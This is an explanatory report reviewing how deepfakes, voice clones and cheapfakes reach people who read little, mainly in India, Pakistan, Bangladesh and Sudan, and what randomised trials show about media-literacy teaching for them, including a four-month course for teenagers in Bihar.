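# Which interventions against synthetic media work for low-literacy populations

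## What do low literacy and synthetic media mean here, and how is success measured?

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings and videos that artificial intelligence (AI) has made or substantially altered. They pose a particular problem for people who read little or not at all, many of whom now get their news from voice notes, pictures and clips on a phone. Schools, fact-checkers, radio stations and phone platforms have tried defences against false content ranging from lessons to caps on forwarding, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials. Most of those trials concerned false claims in general, and many recruited people who read well. Applying their results to a farmer who cannot read and has just heard a faked voice note requires some inference, which can go wrong even in how the terms are defined.

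### Reading, schooling and phone skills

Low literacy here means being unable to read and understand a short everyday text with ease in any language. Official statistics use a lower standard. For the literacy rate of UNESCO, the UN's education agency, a literate person is someone who can read and write, with understanding, one simple sentence about daily life (Montoya, *SDG 4.6.2*, 2025). Some countries test people, while others just ask them whether they are literate. Someone counted as literate may still not understand a forwarded message or a written warning. Our World in Data, in *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), cautions that the rate does not show whether a person can follow written health instructions, and that such skills are much harder to measure across countries.

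Even by this low standard, about one adult in eight could not read in 2024. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) puts adult literacy at 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the number of adults who could not read at 739 million, two-thirds of them women, with six in ten living in sub-Saharan Africa or Central and Southern Asia. The UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* page gives 754 million for the same year. This difference matters less than the state of the data. Montoya shows that only 112 countries had adult figures for the decade to 2024, compared with 132 for the decade to 2004. The number of people with low literacy in the wider sense must be larger than either count, but it can't be given reliably to the nearest million.

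Researchers often use low schooling as a stand-in for low literacy, but many people who finish primary school read poorly. According to the UN Statistics Division, 88% of children completed primary school in 2024, but only 58% of pupils could read at the minimum expected level by the end of primary school in 2019, the year of the latest global estimate.

Digital literacy is skill in using phones, apps and the internet and in judging what one finds there. It is only loosely related to reading ability. A trader who never went to school can be skilled with voice notes, while a retired teacher may not know how to check where a video came from. UN figures on digital skills cover only internet users in countries that report data. Among these users, 84% have at least basic skills in communicating online and 57% have at least basic skills in staying safe there.

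The big surveys cover whole populations, so it is harder to tell how many people who cannot read have a phone or WhatsApp. For *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), the mobile operators' association GSMA interviewed adults face to face in 15 low- and middle-income countries. In rural India, 78% owned a phone and 47% used mobile internet. The figures were 90% and 28% in rural Nigeria, 70% and 15% in rural Ethiopia, and 87% and 73% in rural Mexico. GSMA lists poor literacy and digital skills among the main things that keep people offline, so people who cannot read probably use mobile internet at lower rates. Some do use WhatsApp, because focus groups on the app held by London School of Economics (LSE) researchers in four Indian states in 2019 included users who could not read. Lokniti's *Social media Political Behaviour* (2019) found that about a third of Indian voters used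 WhatsApp.

People can hear what is on a phone without owning one. In the rural Philippines, more people use mobile internet (69%) than own a phone that can connect to it (61%), so some must use other people's phones. Badrinathan and Chauchard, in *Researching and Countering Misinformation in the Global South*, add that false stories reach some groups offline, by word of mouth or through local networks. A safeguard inside an app doesn't directly help people who hear a story that way.

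### Fakes with AI and without it

Synthetic media includes AI-generated images that show no real person, such as a picture of a flooded village made from a typed request. A deepfake shows a real person appearing to say or do something they did not, as when a health minister seems to call a vaccine poison in a video. A voice clone is AI-made speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Parents who cannot read can still understand a voice note in which their daughter, working abroad, seems to beg them for money.

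A cheapfake is misleading media that people make without AI, by cutting, slowing, miscaptioning or reusing real footage. Robert Blair and colleagues mention one in Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), a review of trials for policymakers. It was a falsely attributed video that probably contributed to ethnic violence in Côte d'Ivoire. According to a May 2021 news report they cite, ten people were wounded. A cheapfake and a deepfake may look equally real on a small screen, but the difference matters for designing defences, because software that looks for traces of AI will find none in genuine footage with a false story attached.

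Inoculation, also known as prebunking, shows people weakened examples of a deceptive technique so that they recognise it when they later encounter a fake. Once a fake is spreading, a platform can add friction, a small obstacle or delay between seeing content and sharing or opening it. A forwarding limit, which caps how many chats a message can go to at once, is a blunt form of friction. Platforms can also attach an AI label, a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. Provenance data, which are meant for machines, are stored in or alongside a file and record where it came from and how it changed. A watermark is a signal embedded in the image or sound itself that software can detect but people normally cannot perceive.

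Debunking means correcting a particular false claim after it has spread. The correction may come from a tipline, a phone or chat number where people send doubtful content and fact-checkers reply. It may also come from a trusted messenger, someone local people tend to believe, such as a relative, teacher, health worker or religious leader.

### How a trial counts success

If people who attend a charity's course on false news later do better on a test than their neighbours, the course may not be the reason. The Democratic Erosion brief explains that people who sign up for such a course probably differ from those who don't in schooling, income and motivation. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the course by lottery, and the others get nothing or a lesson on something unrelated. Because only chance separates the groups, a later gap between them that is too big to be luck can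 be attributed to the course.

The simplest approach is to measure belief by showing or playing people some true and some false items and asking whether each is true. Researchers may also measure sharing intention by asking whether people would pass an item on. Actual sharing would be better evidence, but WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so outsiders can't track them. The Democratic Erosion review selected trials that measured people's ability to tell true from false or their intention to share, so even its good results are based on people's answers to questions.

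Belief in false items is a poor yardstick if it stands alone, and this is why many trials report discernment:

discernment = share of true items accepted − share of false items accepted

A person who believes everything scores zero, and so does a person who believes nothing. Here is an invented example with two courses.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
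| Before training | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| After course A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| After course B | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

Course B cut belief in false items by 15 points, against A's ten, but it cut belief in true items by just as much. B would still look better than A in a trial that tested only false items, even though its pupils became more suspicious and no better at telling true from false. This is worse in daily life than it looks in the table, because most messages are not false. Badrinathan and Chauchard cite work on WhatsApp in which misinformation made up a minor share of the content. If ten of every 100 messages are false, course B leads people to reject 13 or 14 more true messages and only one or two more false ones. The same essay mentions a real trial in which people got better at spotting falsehoods while their belief in true news fell. General suspicion also adds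 to the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as an AI fake.

Discernment also has a weakness, because it assumes that someone can say which items are true, and often that trustworthy sources exist. Badrinathan and Chauchard point out that where the state or private interests have captured the press, such sources may be missing or may be divisive.

Researchers report effects in two units. The simpler one is the percentage point. If acceptance of false items falls from 50% to 40%, it has fallen by 10 percentage points, or by 20 percent of its starting level. When people answer on a scale, say from 1 for "surely false" to 4 for "surely true", researchers often divide the difference between the groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 0.8 and a course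 lowers the average rating of false items by 0.16, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who took the course would then be more sceptical than about 58% of those who didn't.

Comparing trials in standard deviations takes care, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much scores vary between people. A ten-point drop from 50% on a single yes-or-no question is 0.2 standard deviations. If researchers instead average many questions per person, and those averages have a standard deviation of 25 points, the same drop is 0.4.

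For courses that people can skip, the result also depends on whether researchers count everyone they invited or only those who attended. Suppose they invite 1,000 people to a course, leave another 1,000 uninvited, and 600 of the invited attend. Suppose also that, before the course, the kind of person who attends accepts 40% of false items and the kind who stays home accepts 65%, so each group of 1,000 averages 50%. Even if the course has no effect, comparing the 600 attenders (40%) with the uninvited group (50%) will wrongly suggest a ten-point reduction in false items accepted.

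Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them, including no-shows, and here it correctly finds no effect. If the course had lowered the attenders' rate from 40% to 30%, the invited group would average 44%, and the analysis would report a six-point drop. That is smaller than the ten-point benefit to attenders, but it is the right estimate of what inviting a village achieves. The people who miss a course may well be those who read least, in which case leaving them out would make the course look more effective for low-literacy people than it is.

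### Who takes part in the trials

Most of this research comes from rich countries. Badrinathan and Chauchard, citing an earlier review by Blair and colleagues, report that over 80% of experiments on countering misinformation focus on the Global North, while about 84% of humanity lives in countries that the UN classes as less developed. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (Ronzani, 2025) still cited this imbalance in December 2025. Blair and colleagues counted 56 studies of debunking, 25 of inoculation, 24 of credibility labels and only 16 randomised trials of media-literacy teaching, nine of them in the Global North. A November 2023 search for the Democratic Erosion brief found nine more studies, all from low- and middle-income countries. These taught people about false news in general, and the brief's summaries don't mention AI-made pictures or voices.

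Their participants were a mixed lot.

| Where | Who took part, and what they got | Room for people who cannot read? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaya, India | 1,224 residents, chosen at random; an hour's lesson at home | Yes |
| Pakistan | 750 people from low- and middle-income households, found in person; a video, for some with feedback | Yes |
| India, face to face | 2,695 Hindi speakers; six tips for readers of news | Some |
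| India, online | 1,369 Hindi speakers; the same tips | Very little |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1,891 people aged 18 to 30; a four-minute video | Possibly |
| Kenya | 5,316 English-speaking Facebook users; a text message a day | Very little |
| Kenya and Nigeria | 10,531 adults who answered Facebook advertisements; ten tips | Very little |
| 16 countries, rich and poor | 34,286 social media users; four tips | Very little |
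| Nigeria | 470 undergraduates; eight weeks of training | None |

Face-to-face recruitment brought in 4,669 people and online recruitment brought in 51,502, some of them in rich countries. The 16-country trial set quotas for age and sex, which do not ensure that a sample matches the national population in reading ability. Badrinathan and Chauchard note that members of online panels in poorer countries tend to be better educated, and women in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa are badly underrepresented online. Ronzani writes that such panels exclude many of the most disadvantaged people because they lack the internet access or the literacy to join.

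The alternative is to send interviewers, who can reach non-readers by reading the questions aloud and writing down the answers. Ronzani also recommends asking for consent orally or with pictures. But people who have just had a lesson on false news from a visitor can guess which answers the visitor wants, and that may inflate the lesson's apparent benefit. Hearing a fieldworker read a headline in a flat voice is also very different from hearing a voice note from a cousin.

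Surveying people face to face also doesn't show which of them could read. The Democratic Erosion review compares participants by education and digital literacy, neither of which measures reading ability. When a lesson fails among "less educated" villagers, the average combines people who cannot read, people who read slowly and people who read well but left school early. Separating these groups would require a trial that tests reading at the start, even if only by asking each person to read one sentence from a card.

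## Which fakes reach people who read little, and how do they judge them?

### AI's share of the fakes

Researchers can learn what circulates in WhatsApp's encrypted groups only if members share it with them. Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, collected messages from about 400 volunteers in villages in central and northern India, then manually reviewed about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. WhatsApp adds this label once a message is at least five forwards from its original sender. Fewer than a dozen of the items, about half of one percent, were AI-generated.

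Nearly all of those few were pictures or videos. Some showed a futuristic railway station that passed for the new one in the temple town of Ayodhya. One video showed an AI-animated, muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims.

The half-percent figure may be too low. Anyone who sorts items by eye and ear will mistake a good voice clone for a real voice, and a faked plea sent to one family won't spread widely enough to enter such a sample. Garimella also sought a varied group of villagers rather than poor readers specifically, so the figure describes village chats in general.

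Falsehoods made without AI were far more common. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025) obtained 604 viral messages from 31 young men in a village in the Indian state of Jharkhand that same summer. A fact-checker from the village judged more than a quarter of them to be misinformation. If a quarter of the larger sample was also false, at most about 2% of those false items were AI-generated.

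AI-made fakes were still marginal in India's general election in spring 2024. In Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024), Garimella put their share at "maybe 1%". Fact-checkers there described mostly cheapfakes, such as old footage of the home minister, Amit Shah, edited with basic tools so that he seemed to promise an end to caste quotas. Some fakes used AI only for the sound. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian verification service, saw more videos with a synthetic soundtrack than deepfakes, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

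Fact-checkers' figures have risen a good deal since then. Chowdhury's *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts the AI-made items among those examined by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation. Raso's *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines, and unfamiliar actors* (2026) pools the work of nine organisations in Bangladesh for 2025, and Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* (2026) does the same for the national election of February 2026.

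| Where and when | Items counted | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Indian villages, August to October 2023 | 2,000 or so viral WhatsApp items, true and false | under 12 (about 0.5%) |
| India, 2024 | about 1,290 BOOM fact-checks (inferred) | 108 (8.35%) |
| India, 2025 | 1,067 BOOM fact-checks | 219 (20.5%) |
| Bangladesh, 2025 | 4,131 false items | 417 (10%) |
| Bangladesh election, December 2025 to February 2026 | 528 false items about the election | about 12% |

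The village row can't be compared directly with the others because Garimella's volunteers handed over whatever had gone viral in their chats, while fact-checkers choose what to examine. The Bangladeshi posts that fact-checkers cited came from Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, not from private groups. In BOOM's series, the share of AI-made items overstates their growth. The number of these items doubled, but their share went up two and a half times because BOOM published fewer checks in 2025.

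Tallies elsewhere also show that AI fakes are no longer rare in public posts. Pratik Sinha of the Indian site Alt News told Context in 2024 that the site had hardly seen a deepfake that spread misinformation, but in 2025 it checked 39 AI-made videos or images. AI-made fakes in Brazil more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). In Britain, where most adults read well, AI-made content accounts for nearly a quarter of the checks in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). It is unclear how many AI fakes now reach village WhatsApp groups, because none of the newer figures comes from inside them.

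For people who read little, the format of fakes matters as much as their number. In the Bangladeshi election, 54.5% of the false items were graphic cards that mimicked a news outlet's layout. An invented quotation on a card has no effect on someone who can't read it, unless a neighbour reads it out. Videos made up another 30.3%, still images 9.3% and plain text 2.1%. Nearly seven in ten of the AI-made items were videos. By Raso's percentages, AI made somewhat more than a quarter of the false videos, against 12% of all the false items. So among the false items that reach people who watch but don't read, AI's share is probably at least twice that 12%.

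Most false video still takes little effort to make. In 2025 just over half of the false items in Bangladesh were videos, many of them old clips with a new story attached. Researchers at Dismislab, one of the nine organisations, reviewed 288 fake talk shows and single-host videos on YouTube and found that all of them were cut from real interviews, according to The Daily Star's *Fake videos flood YouTube channels in Bangladesh*. They averaged around 12,000 views each, or about 3.5 million in total, while a single AI clip reached 1.6 million. The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI* describes that clip, in which an AI-generated man says that "we Hindus" will vote for the scales, a party's ballot symbol, a message viewers can follow without reading.

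Sinha thinks cheapfakes are also more convincing than AI fakes. He told Context that people recognise an AI recreation of a dead leader as propaganda but tend to believe a real clip with a false label. This was a fact-checker's impression in 2024, not a test result, and AI video has improved since.

Fraud is the biggest gap in the counts. Embarrassment and fear keep people from reporting AI-enabled scams, and systematic data on how common these scams are remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's risks. AI voices are convincing enough to deceive people. In one study that the review cites, listeners took them for real speakers 80% of the time. In 2024, BOOM's fact-checkers were already finding real footage of celebrities dubbed with cloned voices, as well as fakes in which the cricketer Virat Kohli endorsed casino and betting apps.

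### Looks, voices and senders

In the summer of 2021, Shahid, Kamath and colleagues sent four ten-second clips over WhatsApp to 36 Indian phone users, 21 of them villagers, and then interviewed them by phone or video call (*It Matches My Worldview*, 2022). One clip was a genuine video of the actor Shah Rukh Khan. The other three were deepfakes the researchers had made by matching two celebrities' lips to new words and swapping a newsreader's face. Only one person sorted all four correctly. About a third thought every clip was real, and nearly a quarter thought the genuine one was fake.

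Few of these people can have had low literacy. The paper's table lists 28 university graduates among the 36. According to the text, about half of the villagers had less than 12 years of schooling, which doesn't fit the table, but either way most of the group could surely read. There is little reason to expect people who can't read would have done better, though we can't tell from the study how much worse they might do.

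The interviews are more useful than the scores because they show what people were looking for. More than three-quarters had never heard of deepfakes. To most of them, a fake video was one that made a false claim, and some villagers did not know that anyone could tamper with a video. Many blamed blurred frames and out-of-sync lips on a poor connection. That is a sensible guess where connections are often poor, but it means a visible flaw may not raise suspicion. Others paid little attention to the picture. "I just hear what the person is saying," said Aditi, a 34-year-old from a city.

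*Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (Sohail, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-paid workers in Pakistan described similar habits. The researchers recruited 41 adults through factories and residential areas that employ domestic staff, and interviewed 30 of them in Urdu. On average, the participants earned less than the minimum wage of about 141 dollars a month. They called themselves low-literate, but nobody appears to have tested their reading, and the study admitted people with up to 12 years of schooling. But they are much closer than the Indian graduates to the people who most need protection. The interviews covered false content of all kinds, not AI-generated content in particular.

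Many participants judged content first by how it looked. "If it looks real, then it probably is," one said. An authoritative voice also made content convincing. Several said they could recognise a doctored video, and when the researchers showed ten people 12 made-up posts, participants immediately picked out an AI-generated video because the voice and lips didn't match. Better software removes that clue. Another invented post, about a politician, seemed believable because it fit what people already thought of him, and looking more closely would not have helped them.

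When the Pakistani workers couldn't tell from its looks whether something was fake, they asked someone, usually an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader. In the Indian study, three women took doubtful videos to husbands or brothers, who they felt had more "digital and worldly experience". Asking others is reasonable and requires no reading, but it fails when the adviser is also the person who passed on the fake. "If a trusted friend sends something, then you act on it," a Pakistani interviewee said. Krittika, a 40-year-old Indian villager, was sure that she never received fake videos because only her personal contacts had her number.

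Rediff's interview *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025) argues that Indian children learn to defer to their elders, so they don't question what a parent or an uncle forwards.

People share messages partly out of a sense of duty. "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble," one Pakistani worker said, and others described warning friends about scams and physical dangers. One regarded sharing religious messages as a continuing act of charity. The same sense of duty led some to keep stories they doubted to themselves so that they would not spread further. Several regretted sharing something false and tried to correct it. Sohail and colleagues emphasize this moral motive, which distinguishes their interviewees from the careless sharers in many Western accounts. But Smita, a teacher in rural India, told Shahid and colleagues that she would share a video that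 matched her worldview even if it was fake.

People seldom correct one another in front of the group, whatever they feel in private. Garimella and colleagues found only a handful of cases of a member challenging a false message across hundreds of WhatsApp groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Many of the Indian interviewees avoided such conversations for fear of hurting someone's feelings or provoking a backlash.

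### Sudan and the liar's dividend

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by the general known as Hemedti. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how people on X reacted to two recordings from the war's first year, one fake and one genuine.

In March 2024, Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted the fake one, which he said was Burhan ordering an attack on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments under the post and judged that 82.1% expressed distrust of it and 9.4% expressed trust.

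Only 10.3% of the reasons people gave concerned AI or fabrication, so the responses don't show that the public can spot deepfakes. Attacks on Gould and his motives made up 37%, while 19.2% pointed to errors of fact and 15.1% expressed support for the army. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording as real but disputed Gould's account of it. One argued that the buildings Burhan mentioned stood near military sites anyway. People rejected the post for reasons that had little to do with the sound, and Mohamed warns that a fake that suited their politics might well have fooled them. Something similar had already happened with a satirical or cautionary AI recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Its maker or sharers had declared it AI-generated, but it later circulated as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

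Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. In the summer of 2023 someone leaked a conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men made embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and leading politicians. Ardol said AI had made the recording, arguing that his voice was publicly available and that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigators later established that the recording was authentic. But he was broadly right that voices are easy to imitate, and the liar's dividend depends on this. Once people know that a voice can be cloned, a person caught on tape can deny the tape without producing any evidence, and ordinary listeners can't prove him wrong.

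Few commenters believed Ardol's denial. Of the 105 comments that Mohamed examined, 91.4% rejected it and 1.9% (two comments) accepted it. Many of the reasons were technical. Commenters said that AI at the time could not produce three men talking over one another with inside jokes and local slang. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation. The technical argument was fair in 2023, but AI can now produce conversations with several speakers, so someone who hears a similar denial today has to rely mostly on the speaker's reputation. A popular politician could benefit much more from such a denial than Ardol did.

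A rumour about Hemedti suggests how people judge videos. Early in Sudan's war, army supporters claimed that he was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. Many people wanted this to be true. In a Beam Reports survey, 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour either distrusted the video or weren't sure about it.

Comments on X are weak evidence about people who read little. Nearly everyone who writes one can read, and people who comment on wartime politics are more partisan than those who scroll past. X also controls who sees a post, and the most-liked comments come from whichever side is more active in the replies. Nobody had asked the commenters whether they believed the recording, so Mohamed had to infer it from remarks about something else. The exact percentages therefore can't be applied to a village in Darfur. The habit of judging a recording by who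 is behind it does carry over, because Pakistani workers with little schooling described the same habit.

### Reading, searching and doubting a relative

Text-based remedies are poorly suited to people who mainly watch and listen. In 2024 Garimella told Context that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times, and that it spread regardless. The fact-checks were on websites or under posts on other platforms. Even when a written correction reaches someone who can't read, another person has to read it to them, and the nearest person who can may be the relative who sent the fake.

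Advice to look things up is also hard to follow. None of the 21 Indian villagers used online resources to check a doubtful video, and they felt they lacked the skill to do so. The Pakistani workers knew what a proper check would involve, and about a third said that people should look at the big television channels, but hardly anyone did. One estimated that this took 15 to 20 minutes per story, and most had largely given up television for the phone. Checks need to reach such people in speech, in the app where they saw the claim, or through the elder or teacher they would have asked anyway.

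Advice to distrust forwarded messages is even harder to follow, since it can mean telling a young woman that her uncle spreads lies. She may agree and say nothing. The Pakistani workers who stayed quiet about doubtful stories had found a way to doubt them without offending anyone. A lesson could build on this by asking people not to forward a doubtful message, without asking them to challenge the sender.

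Voice clones call for a different approach because the scammer imitates a relative. A mother who trusts her daughter's voice has no reason to question the sender. Ringing her daughter's usual number would expose the fraud without requiring her to read, search or accuse anyone. The interview studies didn't test whether people under pressure would do this.

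## Does media-literacy teaching work where literacy is low?

One media-literacy programme has clearly worked where many people read poorly, a four-month course for teenagers in the Indian state of Bihar. Shorter lessons did little for villagers, though a few minutes of personal feedback helped some townspeople in Pakistan. The best evidence comes from four randomised trials, all of which tested people on ordinary false claims and headlines, not on synthetic media. None of the trials reported separate results for people who can't read.

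### Six tips and a three-minute video

In 2017 Facebook placed tips for spotting false news at the top of people's feeds in 14 countries. One tip warns that if a shocking headline sounds unbelievable, it probably is. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave ten of these tips to Americans soon after the 2018 midterm elections. They also gave two groups of Indians six tips, adapted from Facebook and WhatsApp campaigns in India, during the country's 2019 general election.

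Among the Americans, the tips cut the share who rated a false headline as accurate from 32% to 24%, while belief in mainstream headlines fell by only about two points. The effect was smaller among 3,273 Hindi speakers recruited online, three-quarters of them graduates. Their belief in false headlines fell from 49% to 44% and in true ones from 63% to 60%, which raised discernment, the gap between the two, from 14 points to 16.

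The second Indian group is much more like the people who most need protection. Interviewers visited 3,744 people from the voter rolls of four constituencies in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh. Only 6% had a degree and 11% used WhatsApp. The interviewers conducted the survey aloud because literacy there is low. The tips had no detectable effect. Belief was 62% for false headlines and 72% for true ones.

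The tips were read aloud, so difficulty with reading can't be the main reason they failed. Their content may be, since advice about online headlines is of little use to someone who never sees one. The tips seemed to work about as well for villagers who used WhatsApp as for WhatsApp users elsewhere, but there were only about 400 of these villagers, too few for a reliable estimate. Even in the online Indian group, only 28% could answer all the questions about the tips afterwards, against 66% of the Americans. The rural failure is also a little less clear than it looks, because the gap in discernment gains between the two Indian groups was small enough to be chance.

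Where the tips did work, the effect faded. About three weeks later, the reduction in belief in false headlines was less than half its original size among Americans and no longer detectable among the Indians surveyed online.

Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, recruited 750 people in low- and middle-income parts of Lahore, Pakistan, in 2019. A third watched a three-minute Urdu video on three signs of false news: a missing or untrustworthy source, poor quality such as visibly altered pictures, and language meant to provoke. Another third watched the video, and then an interviewer went back over three false stories they had judged earlier in the visit, telling them which ones they had got right and pointing out the giveaways in each. The last third received neither the video nor the feedback.

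The video alone had no measurable effect. With feedback, people got better at recognising false stories by 0.14 standard deviations. Each answer was either right or wrong, so its standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points, which means the gain was at most seven points. The estimate was about as large four to six weeks later, though less certain. When the researchers phoned people 15 months after the lesson to ask about COVID-19 rumours, they found no overall benefit, only a small one for rumours people hadn't heard before.

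Ali and Qazi also checked whether people had simply learned to call everything false. The feedback group called 59% of items false, against 54% in the group with no lesson, but calling 59% of items false at random would have caught fewer of the false stories than the group with no lesson did. Men got better at telling true from false, while women became more suspicious of both and did not get better at telling them apart. People with weak digital skills gained about 0.07, which could be chance, while those with strong skills gained nearly twice the average.

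The test suited people who read little, because interviewers showed each story as a printed screenshot and also played a recording of it, in Urdu if the original was in English. But few such people took part. The typical participant had 12 years of schooling, and 63% said they could read English on social media.

### An hour at home

In May 2019, interviewers gave a lesson of up to an hour in about 800 homes in Gaya, a city in Bihar, the state with India's lowest literacy rate. The lesson centred on reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, and the website of the fact-checkers Alt News (Badrinathan 2020, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*). The interviewers also explained six tips, corrected four false political stories, and left a flyer. About 400 other people heard about plastic pollution instead. Two weeks later, interviewers returned and asked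 all 1,224 people about 14 stories, 12 of them false.

On average, the lesson did not make people detectably better at judging the stories on the second visit. They had understood it at the time, since fewer than 5% still believed either of two stories that the interviewers had just corrected.

Participants had little room to improve. On average, they correctly rejected 9.9 of the 12 false stories, and fewer than one in ten believed half of them. The trial also included only two true stories, so it can't show much about how well people tell true stories from false ones.

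Participants in Gaya needed their own phone, six months of working internet and WhatsApp, and only a fifth of households had anyone who qualified. That probably shut out most people who couldn't read. In the group that heard about plastic, people with more schooling spotted more of the false stories, but people with more digital skills spotted fewer. Teaching people to use their phones better won't necessarily make them more careful about what they receive.

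The lesson made supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) worse at spotting false stories that favoured the BJP, by 0.135 stories out of six (about two percentage points). It made everyone else better at spotting them, by 0.277 stories (about five points). Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people defend the conclusions they want to reach. Her lesson was openly political and came in the middle of an election, when party workers were knocking on doors several times a day. She cautions that a neutral lesson at a calmer time might do better.

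Both tools also require reading, and neither helps with a voice note. Badrinathan didn't measure whether anyone used the tools after the interviewers left.

### Four months in the village library

Badrinathan and three colleagues then returned to Bihar to test a much longer course (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025, *Countering Misinformation Early*). They enrolled 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and chose by lottery which villages would get the course. Pupils in the other villages took a conversational English course on the same schedule, so both groups attended classes, met other pupils and worked towards a certificate.

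Jeevika, a state agency for rural livelihoods, offered the course as an official programme. Between November 2023 and March 2024, pupils came to community libraries after school for four 90-minute sessions, two or three weeks apart. The sessions total six hours, although Amar and colleagues put the contact time at about ten in an earlier draft. The teachers included schoolteachers, journalists and fact-checkers, and the researchers' partner organisation picked 50 of them from 400 applicants.

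The first session covered what misinformation is and the harm it does, with local examples such as doctored pictures from WhatsApp groups. In the second, pupils learned about biases in their own thinking and in the news. The third covered how to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to pass it on. The last was about vaccines and relatives who spread falsehoods. In it, one pupil played a parent repeating a false story at dinner, and another played the child trying to respond. Pupils also had homework, some of it to discuss with their families, and took home a summary sheet each time.

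Teachers taught pupils to notice emotional language, not to trust a story just because it came from someone of their own community, and to ask whoever knows the subject, which for illness meant the government's community health workers. They didn't tell pupils which newspapers or channels to trust.

Interviewers visited the pupils at home in the weeks after the last session and asked about eight health stories, half of them true. Discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher in the villages that had the course, enough to move the median pupil to the 61st percentile of the comparison group. Six of the eight stories had not come up in class, and the result held when the researchers dropped the other two. Pupils were also more discerning about what they said they would share, by 0.21 standard deviations. Their health choices improved by the same amount, as they worried less about vaccines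 and were less inclined to take a serious illness to a traditional healer. These are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include pupils who skipped classes. Pupils attended three of the four sessions on average.

Four months later the researchers phoned 2,059 randomly chosen pupils. The gain in discernment was still 0.26 on health stories. It was 0.31 on political stories that had gone viral during the 2024 general election, although teachers had avoided politics. The researchers also interviewed one parent or guardian in each of these homes, and the adults in villages with the course were better at judging health stories by 0.27.

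Right after the course, pupils also doubted true stories slightly more, but this effect had disappeared four months later. The course had less effect on their behaviour. It did not make pupils more likely to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would correct rumours in a crisis, or to choose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine as a prize. Boys were an exception, and the researchers think social rules about how girls may behave in public held the girls back. Pupils became less willing to pass on a friend's false story but no more willing to correct the friend. The low-paid Pakistani workers whom Sohail and colleagues interviewed also kept doubtful stories to themselves.

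It isn't clear how well these teenagers could read. They were in grades 8 to 12, but only about half of Indian fifth-graders can read a simple second-grade paragraph, so some of the pupils must have struggled. The researchers measured reading skill at the start and used it to adjust their estimates. They compared pupils by wealth, gender and science knowledge, but they don't list a comparison of strong and weak readers, which would probably be the most useful one here.

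### Why the long course did better

| Trial | Teaching | Falsehoods accepted without teaching | Gain in spotting false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Uttar Pradesh | Six tips, aloud | 62% | None detected |
| Lahore, video only | Three minutes | 27% to 42%, depending on subject | None detected |
| Lahore, video and feedback | A few minutes more | As above | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gaya | Up to an hour | About 17% | None on average |
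| Bihar villages | Six hours over 14 weeks | Varied; 55% believed exorcism cures snake bites | 0.33 standard deviations after four months |

The length of the teaching doesn't fully explain the differences in the table, since a few minutes of feedback in Lahore achieved more than an hour in Gaya. Amar and colleagues lean towards length as the explanation because earlier lessons were one-off events and a six-month programme of fact-checks had effects closer in size to theirs. But they also report that a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire had an effect of 0.12 to 0.15, so their claim that every earlier media-literacy trial in the Global South found no effect is too strong.

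The Bihar trial can't show how many sessions pupils need, because everyone in the treated villages was offered the same four. Pupils who came to only one session showed no gain, and most benefits appeared after three. But keen pupils come more often and might have improved more anyway. The researchers say they lacked the money to try courses of different lengths.

The gap between Bihar and Lahore also arises partly because the two studies scaled their results differently. Ali and Qazi expressed the improvement relative to the spread of single answers, while Amar and colleagues used the spread of pupils' combined scores over several stories, which makes the same improvement look larger. If a Lahore participant's answers to six false stories were unrelated, 0.14 per answer would become about 0.34 per person. The answers are somewhat related, so the comparable figure is lower. Even so, the feedback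 session's effect may have been much closer to the course's than it appears from the published figures. The course has better evidence of lasting benefits, and it worked in a far poorer population.

Age could matter, since teenagers may hold their opinions less firmly than adults, a reason Amar and colleagues give in their earlier draft for choosing them. But the study had no adult class for comparison, and the parents improved on health stories without attending any classes.

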